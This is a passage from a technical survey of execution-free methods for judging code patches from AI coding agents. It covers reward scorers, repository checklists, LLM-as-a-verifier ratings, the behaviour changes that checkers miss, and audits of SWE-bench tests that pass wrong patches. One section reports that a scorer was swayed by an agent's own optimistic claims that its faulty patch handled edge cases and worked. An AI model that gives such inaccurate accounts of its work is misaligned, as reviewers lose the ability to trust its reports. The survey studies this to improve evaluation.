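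On Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts, the final version of the scorer had an ECE of 0.047 and an AUC of 0.768. That AUC means that when it compared a successful attempt with a failed one, it ranked the failed one higher nearly a quarter of the time. The AUC covers attempts at all 500 issues together, so some of it may come from recognising which issues are easy, which doesn't help anyone choose between patches for the same issue.

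AUC also depends on the patches being scored. Shum and colleagues tested a scorer from DeepSWE, an open coding-agent project, and measured AUCs of 0.732 to 0.758, depending on which agent wrote the patches. Zeng and colleagues measured 0.667 for DeepSWE's scorer on their own sample.

### Using scores in training

Shum and colleagues got their best training results by combining the scorer with real tests. An attempt that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 plus its score, and one that fails gets only its score. Unfinished attempts also lose 0.5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so apart from that penalty, a failing attempt can't get a higher reward than a passing one, but the model can still learn from differences between attempts with the same test result.

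| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and scorer | 54.8% | 35.7% |
| Tests only | 51.8% | 33.3% |

With the scorer alone, the model improved quickly at first but levelled off sooner than with the scorer and tests combined. It reached 33.0% on the multilingual benchmark, about the same as with tests alone. With a poorly calibrated scorer, trained on only 5,000 attempts, the model reached 21.0%.

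*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) follows the same rule. The model being trained compares its own attempts, and its preferences adjust their rewards, but never enough to give a failing attempt a higher reward than a passing one.

These combinations still need a test environment for every issue. Zeng and colleagues trained a model without one, using their Dockerless checker for the rewards. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% to 62.0%, compared with 62.4% when real tests provided the rewards. With rewards from DeepSWE's scorer, it stayed at 60.6%. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by only nine issues out of 500. Dockerless also had a reference patch for every training issue.

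Dockerless also helped select training examples. Zeng and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts that agents had made without a working project environment. Training on all of them lowered a model's result from 59.6% to 58.8%, and training on a random 4,000 lowered it to 58.2%. Training on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest raised it to 60.6%.

### The agent's comments on its own work

An agent's trajectory contains its thoughts as well as its actions, and the thoughts are often optimistic. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how much this optimism affects a scoring model. They trained three versions of the model on different parts of the trajectory and had each choose among 26 attempts per issue.

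| What the scorer reads | Accuracy of its verdicts | Issues solved by the chosen patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the scorer relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, and the project page for *R2E-Gym* contrasts this with judging the patch itself, but the results support a weaker claim. Removing the thoughts lowered the figure in the last column by 1.4 percentage points, while removing the whole trajectory lowered it by 5.2. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from losing the rest of the trajectory, such as the output of commands, which is legitimate evidence. No version kept the thoughts and left out the patch, so the experiment can't show whether the thoughts or the patch matters more.

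They also give an example in which the thoughts may have misled the scorer. An agent wrote a faulty patch for SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and the scorer answered YES. The researchers looked at the scorer's attention, a rough guide to which parts of the input influence a model's next token. Attention was highest where the agent said that it had handled the edge cases and that the fix worked. It was also high in a passage containing the output of the agent's own test script, which showed success on two examples. The scorer had some evidence for its answer, but the script had missed the fault.

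Sun and colleagues blame long trajectories for the weak results of YES/NO scorers in their comparison. An agent that solved 55.0% of issues with one attempt reached 59.4% and 59.6% when each of two such scorers chose among eight attempts. It reached 68.2% when their own model, which predicts a test report before giving a score, made the choice. The three models also had different training, so the predicted report may not explain the whole difference.

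### Combining scores with generated tests

Jain and colleagues also trained an agent to write ten tests for each issue and run them on every patch. Choosing patches with these tests and the project's regression tests solved 43.7% of issues, about the same as the scorer's 42.8%. Combining the tests with the scorer solved 51.0%. A single attempt solved 34.4%, and choosing a correct patch whenever the 26 included one would have solved 64.4%.

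The method that combines model scores with tests first keeps only the highest-scoring patches. It then removes those that do worse on the regression tests, and adds each remaining patch's score to the number of new tests it passes. A patch that passes seven new tests and scores 0.85 gets a total of 7.85, so it ranks above one that passes seven and scores 0.60.

The scorer is useful here because the generated tests often can't separate the candidates. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best faulty one. Faulty patches passed a few tests that correct patches failed. Discarding low-scoring patches first reduces the effect of such tests and raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%.

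### Checklists written from the repository

The checklist method of Raghavendra and colleagues needs no trained scorer. An agent writes the checklist from the repository and gives each item a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (essential). A grading model then marks each item as met or not, and the score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items.

For the school website, a short checklist might look like this:

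| Item | Concern | Weight | Developer's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only `average` | size of the edit | 1 | met |
| Returns 0 for an empty list | the issue's requirements | 3 | met |
| Leaves existing tests alone | integrity of the project | 2 | met |
| The student page still shows "no scores yet" | behaviour when run | 2 | not met |

The patch scores 6/8, or 0.75. The agent could write the last item only because it had read `student_page.py`.

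The grader sees the issue, the checklist and the patch, but not the trajectory. Raghavendra and colleagues chose this partly because of Jain and colleagues' finding about the agent's thoughts. They tested the method on 16 patches per issue from each of two models:

| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote and ran | 33.6% | 49.0% |
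| By a model that reads the issue and the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

When the agent had to write the checklist without seeing the repository, results fell by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's. Qwen3-32B's patches lost the whole advantage over judging the patch directly, while Qwen3-Coder's kept more than half of it.

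Writing a checklist cost about $0.25 per issue, and grading cost $0.003 per patch. The ability of the model writing the checklist mattered more than that of the model grading the patches. Ranking Qwen3-Coder's patches with checklists from the strongest models solved about 54% of issues, compared with 43% to 45% with checklists from weaker open models.

A checklist can also catch faults that the tests miss. In one Matplotlib issue, saving a figure with a small inset plot caused a crash. A patch that reported the inset's size as zero stopped the crash and passed the tests, but Matplotlib then ignored the inset when it cropped the saved figure. The patch failed a checklist item that required the inset to keep its position and size.

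Other items are wrong or too strict. Raghavendra and colleagues took patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 review the items they failed. It considered 54% of these failures useful and 46% not, for example because an item demanded one particular way of fixing the bug. The developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 against Claude Sonnet 4.5's checklists. A low score therefore doesn't establish that a patch is faulty, so a reviewer should look at the failed items.

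### Finer scores without training

A simpler approach is to ask an existing model to rate each patch from 1 to 5, but good and bad patches often get the same rating. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most ties by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives one patch a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, the patch scores 4.6. Another patch with chances of 90% and 10% scores 4.9, even though the most likely rating for both is 5.

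They tested this on two attempts to speed up a database query, only one of which was correct, and repeated the comparison 100 times:

| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Faulty attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely rating, 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average rating, 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average rating, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have put the correct attempt first about 56 times, so the averages contain extra information. But they also turn some ties into wrong choices, and a developer who sees only the scores can't tell which ones.

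In the full method, the model sees two attempts side by side and rates them on three questions: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors. Averaging repeated ratings evens out random variation, but it doesn't correct the error if the model misreads a patch the same way every time.

On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among three patches per issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen patches solved 78.2% of the issues, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models. Picking a correct patch whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%, so the method achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the average. Always taking Opus's patch would have solved 76.8%, only seven fewer issues than the method did.

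### Why the top patch may still be wrong

A ranking always puts some patch first, even if every candidate is faulty. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-32B, 48.6% of the issues had no correct patch among the 16 candidates. The checklist method still chose a patch for every issue, and 59.4% of its choices failed the tests, although it did better than every other method they compared. With Shum and colleagues' scorer and a much stronger coding model, the chosen patch was still faulty for about a quarter of the issues.

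A developer deciding whether to accept a single patch needs to know how often patches with its score are correct. AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on how the scores order the patches. A well-calibrated score can provide this information, but calibration can change with the source of the patches. The expected calibration error of Shum and colleagues' scorer was 0.047 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max and 0.080 on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, a weaker model.

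Those figures also cover all the attempts, while a developer sees only the top-ranked patch. Choosing the highest of 32 scores favours patches that the model has scored too highly. Even if 90% of all patches scored near 0.9 are correct, the share may be lower among top-ranked patches with that score. A team that plans to merge top-ranked patches should measure the error rate on those patches alone.

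## Behaviour changes that checkers miss

Most studies of execution-free checks count the faulty changes a checker accepted, but few describe them. The descriptions come mainly from three of the studies above, by Ugare and Chandra on repository patches, Gheyi and colleagues on Java refactorings, and Oliveira and colleagues on Python refactorings. These studies record enough misses to show what kinds of change get past a checker, but rarely enough to show how common each kind is.

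### Calls not followed to the end

Suppose someone fixes `average` by returning `None` for an empty list, while the maintainers' version returns 0. A checker has to decide whether the project's tests would give the same results for both.

```python
# stats.py, with the new fix
def average(scores):
    if not scores:
        return None
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)

# report.py, unchanged
row.append(average(scores))
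write_row(row)

# export.py, unchanged
def write_row(row):
    print(",".join(f"{x:.1f}" for x in row))
```

A list can hold `None`, so a checker that stops reading at `row.append` finds nothing wrong. One call later, in `export.py`, Python raises an exception because it can't format `None` with one decimal place. A test that exports a class with an empty list of scores would pass with the maintainers' fix and fail with this one.

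Claude Opus 4.5 made errors of this kind even when it had to fill in Ugare and Chandra's form. It typically accepted hard pairs wrongly because it hadn't traced a path or had overlooked an assertion. Incomplete tracing was also one of the three main causes of its errors on the sampled patches. Ugare and Chandra don't show the code for these errors or say how many had each cause.

The paper does include a similar failure from its questions about real code. The question was whether a program needs the check `if not build_directory`. Opus traced five functions, found that the directory setting could be empty, and answered that the check was necessary. It had not followed the path through the constructor of the `Runner` class, which already raises an exception when the directory is missing. In a review of a patch that deleted the check, this mistake would have caused a false alarm, but failing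 to read a function can just as easily make a checker miss a real difference.

Opus also stopped too early when it had to locate bugs from a failing test. In one case the test called a parser, but the bug was in a separate class that held the parser's settings, and Opus consistently overlooked that class. In another, a method in the Java library Mockito called itself until the program crashed. Opus identified that method as the bug when given the ordinary prompt, but with the form it traced the crash to an earlier line that had stored a type variable as its own definition.

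A reader can check where each trace in the explanation ends. If the last step passes a value to a function and the explanation gives no file and line for that function's body, the checker may never have read that code.

### Overlooked assertions

A test can contain several assertions, which are the statements that compare a result with what the test expects. This invented test has two:

```python
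def test_empty():
    result = average([])
    assert result == 0
    assert isinstance(result, int)
```

The developer's patch from the first example returns 0.0, which equals 0 but is not an integer, so it passes the first assertion and fails the second. The maintainers' fix passes both. A checker that evaluates only the first assertion will label the two patches equivalent.

The published form makes this mistake easy because it has one PASS or FAIL field per test and patch, which an agent can fill in after reading half the test. A form with one line per assertion might help, although Ugare and Chandra did not try one. With the published form, a reviewer can count the assertions in the test and check whether the explanation covers that many.

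### Library behaviour guessed from a name

Most programs call third-party libraries, and a checker may not have their source code. In Ugare and Chandra's experiments, the project's dependencies were not installed, so the agent often could not read the library code. Opus then guessed from a library function's name what the function did, and this was the second main cause of its errors on the sampled patches.

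The paper gives no example, but a change to the school website shows how such a guess can go wrong:

```diff
-    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
+    return np.mean(scores)
```

The `mean` function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, treats an empty list differently from the old line, although its name suggests an exact replacement. The old line raises an exception, which the student page catches to display "no scores yet". NumPy's `mean` issues a warning and returns `nan` ("not a number"), so the page would display "nan".

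A current model has probably learned this about NumPy. The risk should be greater with an obscure package, a company's internal library, or a function whose behaviour changed between versions.

A related miss involved the Django patch that called `format`. The form helped there because it made the agent look up the definition of `format`. When the source isn't available, the agent can't look up a definition but still has to fill in the form.

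When a model guesses what a function does, its explanation often just restates the name, saying that `validate_input` validates the input or that `safe_join` joins paths safely. An explanation based on the source or the documentation usually includes a detail that the name doesn't reveal, such as what the function returns for an empty list.

### Differences noticed but dismissed

In the third group of errors on the sampled patches, Opus found a real difference between the two patches and then wrongly decided that it would not affect the tests. Again the paper prints no code. Here is an invented case in which both patches make `average` reject an empty list:

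```python
# Patch 1
raise ValueError("no scores to average")

# Patch 2
raise ValueError("empty list")

# Test
with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="no scores"):
    average([])
```

A checker might report that the patches raise the same exception and differ only in wording. But the test also requires the message to contain the words "no scores", so it passes with Patch 1 and fails with Patch 2.

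This error is partly due to the form, which limits the agent to edge cases that the tests use. The agent therefore has to dismiss some differences, and it is often right to do so. But readers can't tell a correct dismissal from a wrong one unless the agent says which tests it checked.

Incomplete tracing and guessed library behaviour can cause either kind of error, but wrongly dismissing a difference causes only missed changes, because the agent discards its own evidence that the patches differ. This mistake is also the easiest of the three for readers to catch, since the difference is already mentioned in the explanation. Readers can search for words such as "cosmetic", "minor" or "does not affect", and if no test or caller is named next to them, they can look for one that depends on the difference.

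### Definition order and indentation in Python

Oliveira and colleagues print a missed change in full. The refactoring tool Rope moved a constant in the TextBlob library into a new function:

```diff
 class TSV(DelimitedFormat):
-    delimiter = "\t"
+    delimiter = extracted_method()
+
+def extracted_method():
+    return "\t"
```

The edit makes Python raise a `NameError` while loading the file, so no other file can import it. Python runs the body of a class as soon as it reaches it, and this class body uses `extracted_method`, which is defined further down. GPT-OSS-20B accepted the edit, which looks harmless because the new function returns the same tab character that the old line contained.

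The same order would be safe inside a function. If `average` calls a helper `total`, `total` can come later in the file, because Python looks up the name only when `average` runs. A checker therefore has to account for when a line runs as well as what it does.

GPT-5.2 Thinking caught the fault and identified its exact cause, which is that the class calls the function before the file has defined it. The explanation matters because the model flagged nearly every diff, so a flag alone would mean little.

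GPT-OSS-20B missed about six changes in total, and the paper describes only this one. It names indentation as a recurring source of the model's errors in both directions, without a count. Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to determine which block the line belongs to, so moving a line sideways can change what the program does:

```diff
 for scores in groups:
     row = [average(scores)]
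-    write_row(row)
+write_row(row)
```

In this invented example, the program writes a row for every group before the edit, but only the last row after it. The two versions of the changed line differ only in indentation, which appears in a diff as a few extra or missing spaces after the plus or minus sign.

The study's prompt told the model to ignore changes that affect only whitespace. This is safe for Java, where braces mark the blocks, but in Python it would tell the model to ignore the edit above. The instruction can't explain the `TSV` miss, because that edit also changed text, and the study records no miss caused by the instruction. Anyone who reuses the prompt for Python should still limit the instruction to blank lines and spaces within a line.

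Two kinds of line in a Python diff are worth checking twice. One is a new call outside any function, where the called function should be defined earlier in the file or imported. The other is a line where only the indentation changed.

### Renames that change which definition runs

Renaming looks like the safest refactoring, but the new name may already mean something. In this invented Java example, a developer renames `extra` to `bonus`:

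```java
class A {
    int bonus() { return 10; }
}
class B extends A {
    int extra() { return 20; }          // becomes: int bonus()
    int total() { return bonus(); }     // before: A's bonus, 10
}
```

Class `B` inherits `bonus` from `A`, so `total` returns 10 before the change. After the rename, `B` has its own `bonus`, which overrides the inherited one, so `total` returns 20. The program still compiles, and the text of `total` hasn't changed. Fields can collide similarly, because a field in `B` hides a field of the same name in `A`.

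Two of the hardest behaviour changes in the Java study were renames. GPT-5.4 judged every program five times and accepted case 112, a renamed method, each time. It got case 281, a renamed field, wrong in four runs, sometimes accepting the change and sometimes reporting a compilation error that didn't exist. GPT-OSS-20B accepted case 281 in three of its five runs. Gheyi and colleagues print neither program, so a name collision like the one above is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

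These two cases, which GPT-5.4 kept misreading, account for at least six of the ten times it accepted a behaviour change. Asking it again would have helped little with case 112. GPT-5.4 also failed on both cases when the researchers added harmless clutter to the original programs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B classified both cases correctly on their first run. But Claude accepted three other behaviour changes, which the paper identifies only by number.

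The quickest way to check a rename is to search the old code for the new name. A match in a parent class, a subclass or the surrounding scope means the rename may have changed which definition the program uses, even if every caller looks right.

### Code that can't compile, judged as if it ran

Case 104 in the Java study came from the refactoring tool in NetBeans, which replaced a variable with the expression that it held. In outline:

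```java
// Before
Integer iii = flag ? 1 : 2;
iii.byteValue();

// After
(flag ? 1 : 2).byteValue();
```

In Java, an `int` is a plain value without methods, and an `Integer` is an object with methods. The original declaration converted an `int` to an `Integer`, so the next line could call `byteValue`. Without the variable, the expression stays an `int`, and the compiler rejects the call.

GPT-5.4 accepted this change in all five runs, while GPT-OSS-20B identified the compilation error every time. The smaller model performed much worse across the whole set, so overall accuracy doesn't predict which model will catch a given fault.

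In 30 of its 46 errors on such code over the five runs, GPT-5.4 objected for the wrong reason. It reported a change in behaviour, describing what the program would do if it ran. GPT-OSS-20B did the same in 105 of its 221 errors. In their other errors, both models accepted the program.

The study also breaks down the first run by type of refactoring. The table gives the percentage of compilation errors that each model classified correctly:

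| Refactoring | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Push Down Method (move it to a subclass) | 0 | 100 |
| Rename Method | 50 | 90 |
| Pull Up Method (move it to a parent class) | 69 | 88 |
| Inline Method | 73 | 100 |
| Move Method | 79 | 93 |
| Inline Variable | 80 | 70 |
| Extract Local Variable | 100 | 100 |

Some rows are based on very few programs, such as the ten Inline Variable cases and the six Push Down Method cases of both kinds of fault. A wrong classification also isn't always a missed change, since the model may have reported a fault but given it the wrong label. Still, the faults that GPT-OSS-20B misclassified in every run come from edits that move or rename a declaration, or replace it with its contents, so that a name, an inherited member or a type no longer fits its surroundings.

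A reader can look up the type of any expression that replaces a variable, and check that the file declares or imports every name in the added lines. A model accepted the Grafana patch in PatchEval even though it used a package that the file did not import. For compiled languages, the compiler does both checks faster and without mistakes.

### Effects outside the diff

Some changes look harmless because the code that they break is in another file. Suppose a developer tidies up `stats.py` by removing an import that nothing in the file uses:

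```diff
-from math import isnan
-
 def average(scores):
     return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

If `report.py` contains the line `from stats import isnan`, the file will now fail as soon as Python loads it, and nothing in the diff shows this.

Few misses of this kind have been recorded, partly because the experiments on refactorings were unlikely to detect them. In the Python study, the expert, like the model, saw only the diff. If both overlooked an effect in another file, the study counted the model's answer as correct.

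The Java experiment on large projects has the same gap, because the researchers judged GPT-5.4's acceptances only by the visible code. They recorded no such misses, so their results aren't evidence that such misses are rare.

The clearest recorded case is again the Grafana patch, because the missing import was a fact about the rest of the file.

A checker's claim that "no other code uses this" should come with a search of the repository, because a diff alone can't establish it. Diffs that remove, rename or move something other files can import deserve the most suspicion.

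### Remembered algorithms

A study of test writing points to another possible cause of missed changes. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, altered short Java and Python programs and asked models to write tests for the altered code. One program reads a number `n`, then reads `n` strings and prints how many different ones it received. The researchers made it ignore the last string:

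```diff
-for _ in range(n):
+for _ in range(n - 1):
```

GPT-5.2 was given only the altered program, in a new session, and asked to write tests that pass on it. One test supplied ten different strings and expected 10, but the altered program prints 9. The original program would return 10, although the model had not been given that program in the session.

The pattern held across eight models. They wrote 119,163 tests for programs with a one-line change in behaviour, such as a shifted loop boundary, a swapped operator or two arguments in the wrong order. Of these tests, 23,977 failed. More than 99% of the failing tests ran the altered part of the code and passed on the original program.

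Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on algorithms from their training data. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits others. A model could have missed the `- 1`, or it could have treated a program that reads `n` and then loops `n - 1` times as a likely mistake and written a test for what the programmer probably meant. In each case, the test would fail on the altered program and pass on the original.

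The size of the effect is also uncertain. The pass rate fell from 100% on the original programs to 66% after changes in behaviour, but it also fell to 79% after harmless edits, such as adding an empty `else` block or renaming a variable. The researchers had kept only programs that passed every test in a model's first set, and a second set would probably have contained some failures even with unchanged code. The gap between 79% and 66% is therefore a better guide to the effect of changed behaviour than the fall from 100%.

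All of this concerns writing tests, so it suggests why checkers might miss changes but doesn't show that they miss them for this reason. A checker that receives a diff sees the altered line marked with a plus sign, but the models in this experiment had to notice the line unaided. The experiment is closer to checking code against a written requirement, where the model sees only the new code. If that code resembles a well-known algorithm, the checker might describe the algorithm instead of the code. A reader can guard against this by checking whether the checker's explanation quotes the unusual line and by working through one small input by hand.

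### Concurrency, precision, timing and speed

The evidence is thinnest for faults that don't produce a plainly wrong result every time. The studies cited here give no miss rates for concurrency, numerical precision, timing or performance faults.

The two recorded concurrency misses come from the follow-up to *EquiBench*, where o3-mini accepted two graphics programs that lacked a wait instruction. There are no larger tests of such faults. Some programs in the Java set use synchronisation, but the set has few or no examples of `volatile`, a keyword that controls how one thread's changes become visible to others. TextBlob doesn't use `async` or `await`, Python's keywords for tasks that take turns running.

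The scoring in the Java study would also have disadvantaged a model that found a concurrency fault. To get credit for reporting a behaviour change, the model had to supply a test that doesn't depend on time or concurrency, and such a test can't reliably expose a fault that appears only when threads run in a particular order.

Numerical precision is a problem because computers round most fractions, and the order of operations affects the rounding:

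```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3    # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)    # 0.6
```

A refactoring that regroups a sum can change the result slightly because of rounding, which may change the outcome of an exact comparison elsewhere in the program. *EquiBench* deliberately ignores rounding differences in its graphics programs, so it can't measure whether models notice them. The nearest evidence is that Opus 4.5 failed to locate a bug in a Java routine that computes the eigenvalues of a matrix. Ugare and Chandra attribute this to a lack of specialist knowledge, but the task was to find the faulty lines rather than to judge a change.

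The Python study's prompt includes timing as part of behaviour, but none of the 13 bugs the study found in Rope involves timing. The Java study's definition omits timing, and most tests don't detect a slowdown unless the program hits a time limit. A patch that makes a page load in ten seconds instead of one could therefore count as "equivalent" under most definitions in use.

The studies cited here also don't report miss rates by bug type for ordinary bugs in short functions, such as a wrong operator or a missing step.

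### Signs to look for

The table lists the misses by kind. Some of the evidence comes from error analyses without counts, which show that a miss happens but not how often.

| Kind of miss | Evidence | Models | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call path not followed to the end | Error analysis, no count by cause | Claude Opus 4.5 | The trace ends at a function without giving its file and line |
| Test assertion overlooked | Error analysis, no separate count | Claude Opus 4.5 | The explanation discusses fewer assertions than the test contains |
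| Library behaviour guessed from a name | Error analysis, and the related Django `format` case | Claude Opus 4.5 | The description of a function only restates its name |
| Difference noticed but dismissed | Error analysis, no count by cause | Claude Opus 4.5 | "Minor" or "cosmetic", with no test or caller named |
| Python definition order | One printed case, `TSV.delimiter` | GPT-OSS-20B; GPT-5.2 caught it | A new call outside any function, with the definition further down |
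| Python indentation | Named as a recurring source of errors, no count | GPT-OSS-20B | A line that changed only in its leading spaces |
| Rename that may change which definition runs | Java cases 112 and 281, code not printed | GPT-5.4 (both), GPT-OSS-20B (281) | The new name already exists in a related class or scope |
| Code that doesn't compile | Accepted in 16 of 925 and 116 of 925 judgements | GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS-20B | An expression has replaced a variable, or a name has no import |
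| Effect outside the diff | The Grafana import; the refactoring studies could hardly record such misses | A model judge in PatchEval | "Nothing else uses this", without a search |
| Missing synchronisation | Two altered graphics programs | o3-mini | A lock or wait instruction disappears |
| Familiar algorithm assumed | Test writing only, not checking | GPT-5.2 and seven others | The explanation describes the usual algorithm and never quotes the changed line |

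## Measuring how reliable a checker is

A published accuracy figure describes one checker on one set of programs. A developer considering the checker for a project needs to know how many faulty changes it will let through and how many sound ones it will flag. Both numbers depend on how many of the project's changes are faulty, which varies between projects.

### From published rates to expected errors

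Ugare and Chandra assembled 170 hard pairs of patches, 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent. With the form, Opus 4.5's published rates imply 7 false alarms on the equivalent pairs and 12 missed changes on the non-equivalent ones, which matches the paper's total of 19 errors. The false-alarm rate is 7%, and the miss rate is 12/70, or about 17%.

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes to check, and 100 of them alter behaviour when they shouldn't. At these rates the checker misses about 17 of the 100 and flags 63 of the 900 sound changes. The 17 it misses make up 2% of the 854 changes it accepts. The table repeats the calculation for a project where 300 of the 1,000 changes alter behaviour.

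| | 100 alter behaviour | 300 alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Altered and flagged | 83 | 249 |
| Altered but accepted (missed changes) | 17 | 51 |
| Sound and accepted | 837 | 651 |
| Sound but flagged (false alarms) | 63 | 49 |
| Share of accepted changes that are wrong | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Share of flagged changes that are sound | 43% | 16% |

If $p$ is the share of changes that alter behaviour, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

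$$\text{share of accepted changes that are wrong} = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The checker has the same error rates in both projects, but a change it accepts is more than three times as likely to be wrong in the second. Its flags, however, are more often right in the second project. In the first, 43% of the changes it flags have nothing wrong with them.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a checker's reliability. The checker was 88.8% accurate on the hard pairs but would be 92% accurate in the first project, only because sound changes are more common there and the checker is better at recognising them than unsound ones.

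The calculation is impossible for Opus's better-known result, 93% accuracy on 200 sampled patches, because the 14 errors could be missed changes, false alarms or a mix of both. If all 14 were missed changes, the checker would miss 14 of the 100 altered changes in the first project and raise no false alarms. If all 14 were false alarms, it would miss none and flag 126 sound changes.

The rates may also not carry over to other code. Ugare and Chandra picked look-alike patches but let the checker read the deciding tests, so its miss rate on ordinary changes could be lower or higher. Most earlier automatic patch checkers didn't use language models, but some had this problem. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-evaluation of nine earlier checkers on 1,988 patches from a different repair system. Those that relied on text similarity or training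 examples did worse on the new patches. Language models are open to the same problem, since their error rates in Li's experiment varied widely between versions of a single coding agent.

### How precise a measured rate is

Even if the code is similar, a rate measured on a small sample is only an estimate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that about 95% of such ranges, over many repeated samples, would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula works well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$, it gives

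$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For a result of 93% on 200 patches, the interval is roughly 89% to 96%. The separate error rates are less certain because they come from fewer cases. The interval is 10% to 28% for 12 missed changes in 70 pairs, and 3% to 14% for 7 false alarms in 100 pairs. In the first project above, the checker could therefore miss from 10 to 28 of the 100 altered changes.

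These intervals assume that the cases are independent. SWE-bench takes its issues from only 12 Python repositories, and a checker that misunderstands something about Django may misjudge several Django patches. The real uncertainty is then larger than the intervals indicate.

Comparing two checkers reliably takes many cases. In *RoboBugBench* (Tuzikov, 2026), three models tried to repair 33 defects in robot navigation software and fixed 12, 10 and 8. If the best and worst models truly differed by that much, a comparison on 33 defects would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. Tuzikov estimates that reaching it four times in five would take 101 defects.

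### Tests that accept wrong patches

Ugare and Chandra measured equivalence modulo tests, for which test results are the right labels. But many readers want to know whether the patch is correct, and when test results are used as labels for that, mistakes in the tests become mistakes in the labels.

One Django issue asked for the database password to reach PostgreSQL's command-line client through an environment variable, which has to be a string:

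```python
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)    # reference patch
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd         # 25 patches by coding agents
```

The benchmark's test uses the password `secret`, so both versions pass. The second version fails if the password in the settings is a number. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts the 25 patches as wrong, although a numeric password was arguably never valid input.

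Yu and colleagues found these patches by strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A model first wrote tests for code near the reference patch that the old tests didn't reach. It then wrote faulty variants of the reference patch that still passed the tests, and added tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches from 30 agents that had passed the old tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the stronger ones. New tests can be too strict, so the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand. In 53 tasks, they found tests tied to details of the reference patch, and they corrected those tests before counting the failures.

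Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with the fix. When the researchers ran each project's other tests too, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference patch, and 260 (29.6%) behaved differently. Kachroo and colleagues found a similar rate, 28.4%, with their own method.

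A differing patch can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because the issue doesn't specify what should happen. They extrapolate from the 22 to estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. This estimate would be too low if many of the undecided patches are also wrong.

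The headline figures of two other audits are easy to misread. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) called 55.36% of one early agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified suspicious, but only 22.3% were incorrect or incomplete. For most of the others, the issue's text seems to have already contained the solution, which makes a patch easy to write but not wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) rejected 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) with added tests. That rate probably covers only the tasks whose tests it had improved, because its added tests rejected just 105 of the 11,041 patches that Yu and colleagues ran them on.

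The most recent audit covers SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks for training coding agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to review 1,854 passing patches. A patch counted as wrong only if both models rejected it and running a script confirmed the fault. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference fix, but a different output on the patch. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong, and the models left another 37.3% undetermined.

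The rule detects only patches that break behaviour that already worked, so it misses incomplete fixes. It may also reject some correct patches. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 patches that the rule had marked incorrect, without seeing its verdicts. One judged 10 of them incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect.

| Audit | Passing patches | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+* | One agent, SWE-bench Verified | Incorrect or incomplete | 22.3% |
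| Wang and colleagues | 877, SWE-bench Verified | Fails the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| | | Behaves differently from the reference | 29.6% |
| *UTBoost* | 584, SWE-bench Verified | Fails added tests | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, SWE-bench Verified | Fails stronger tests | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854, SWE-Gym | Breaks existing behaviour | 26.1% |

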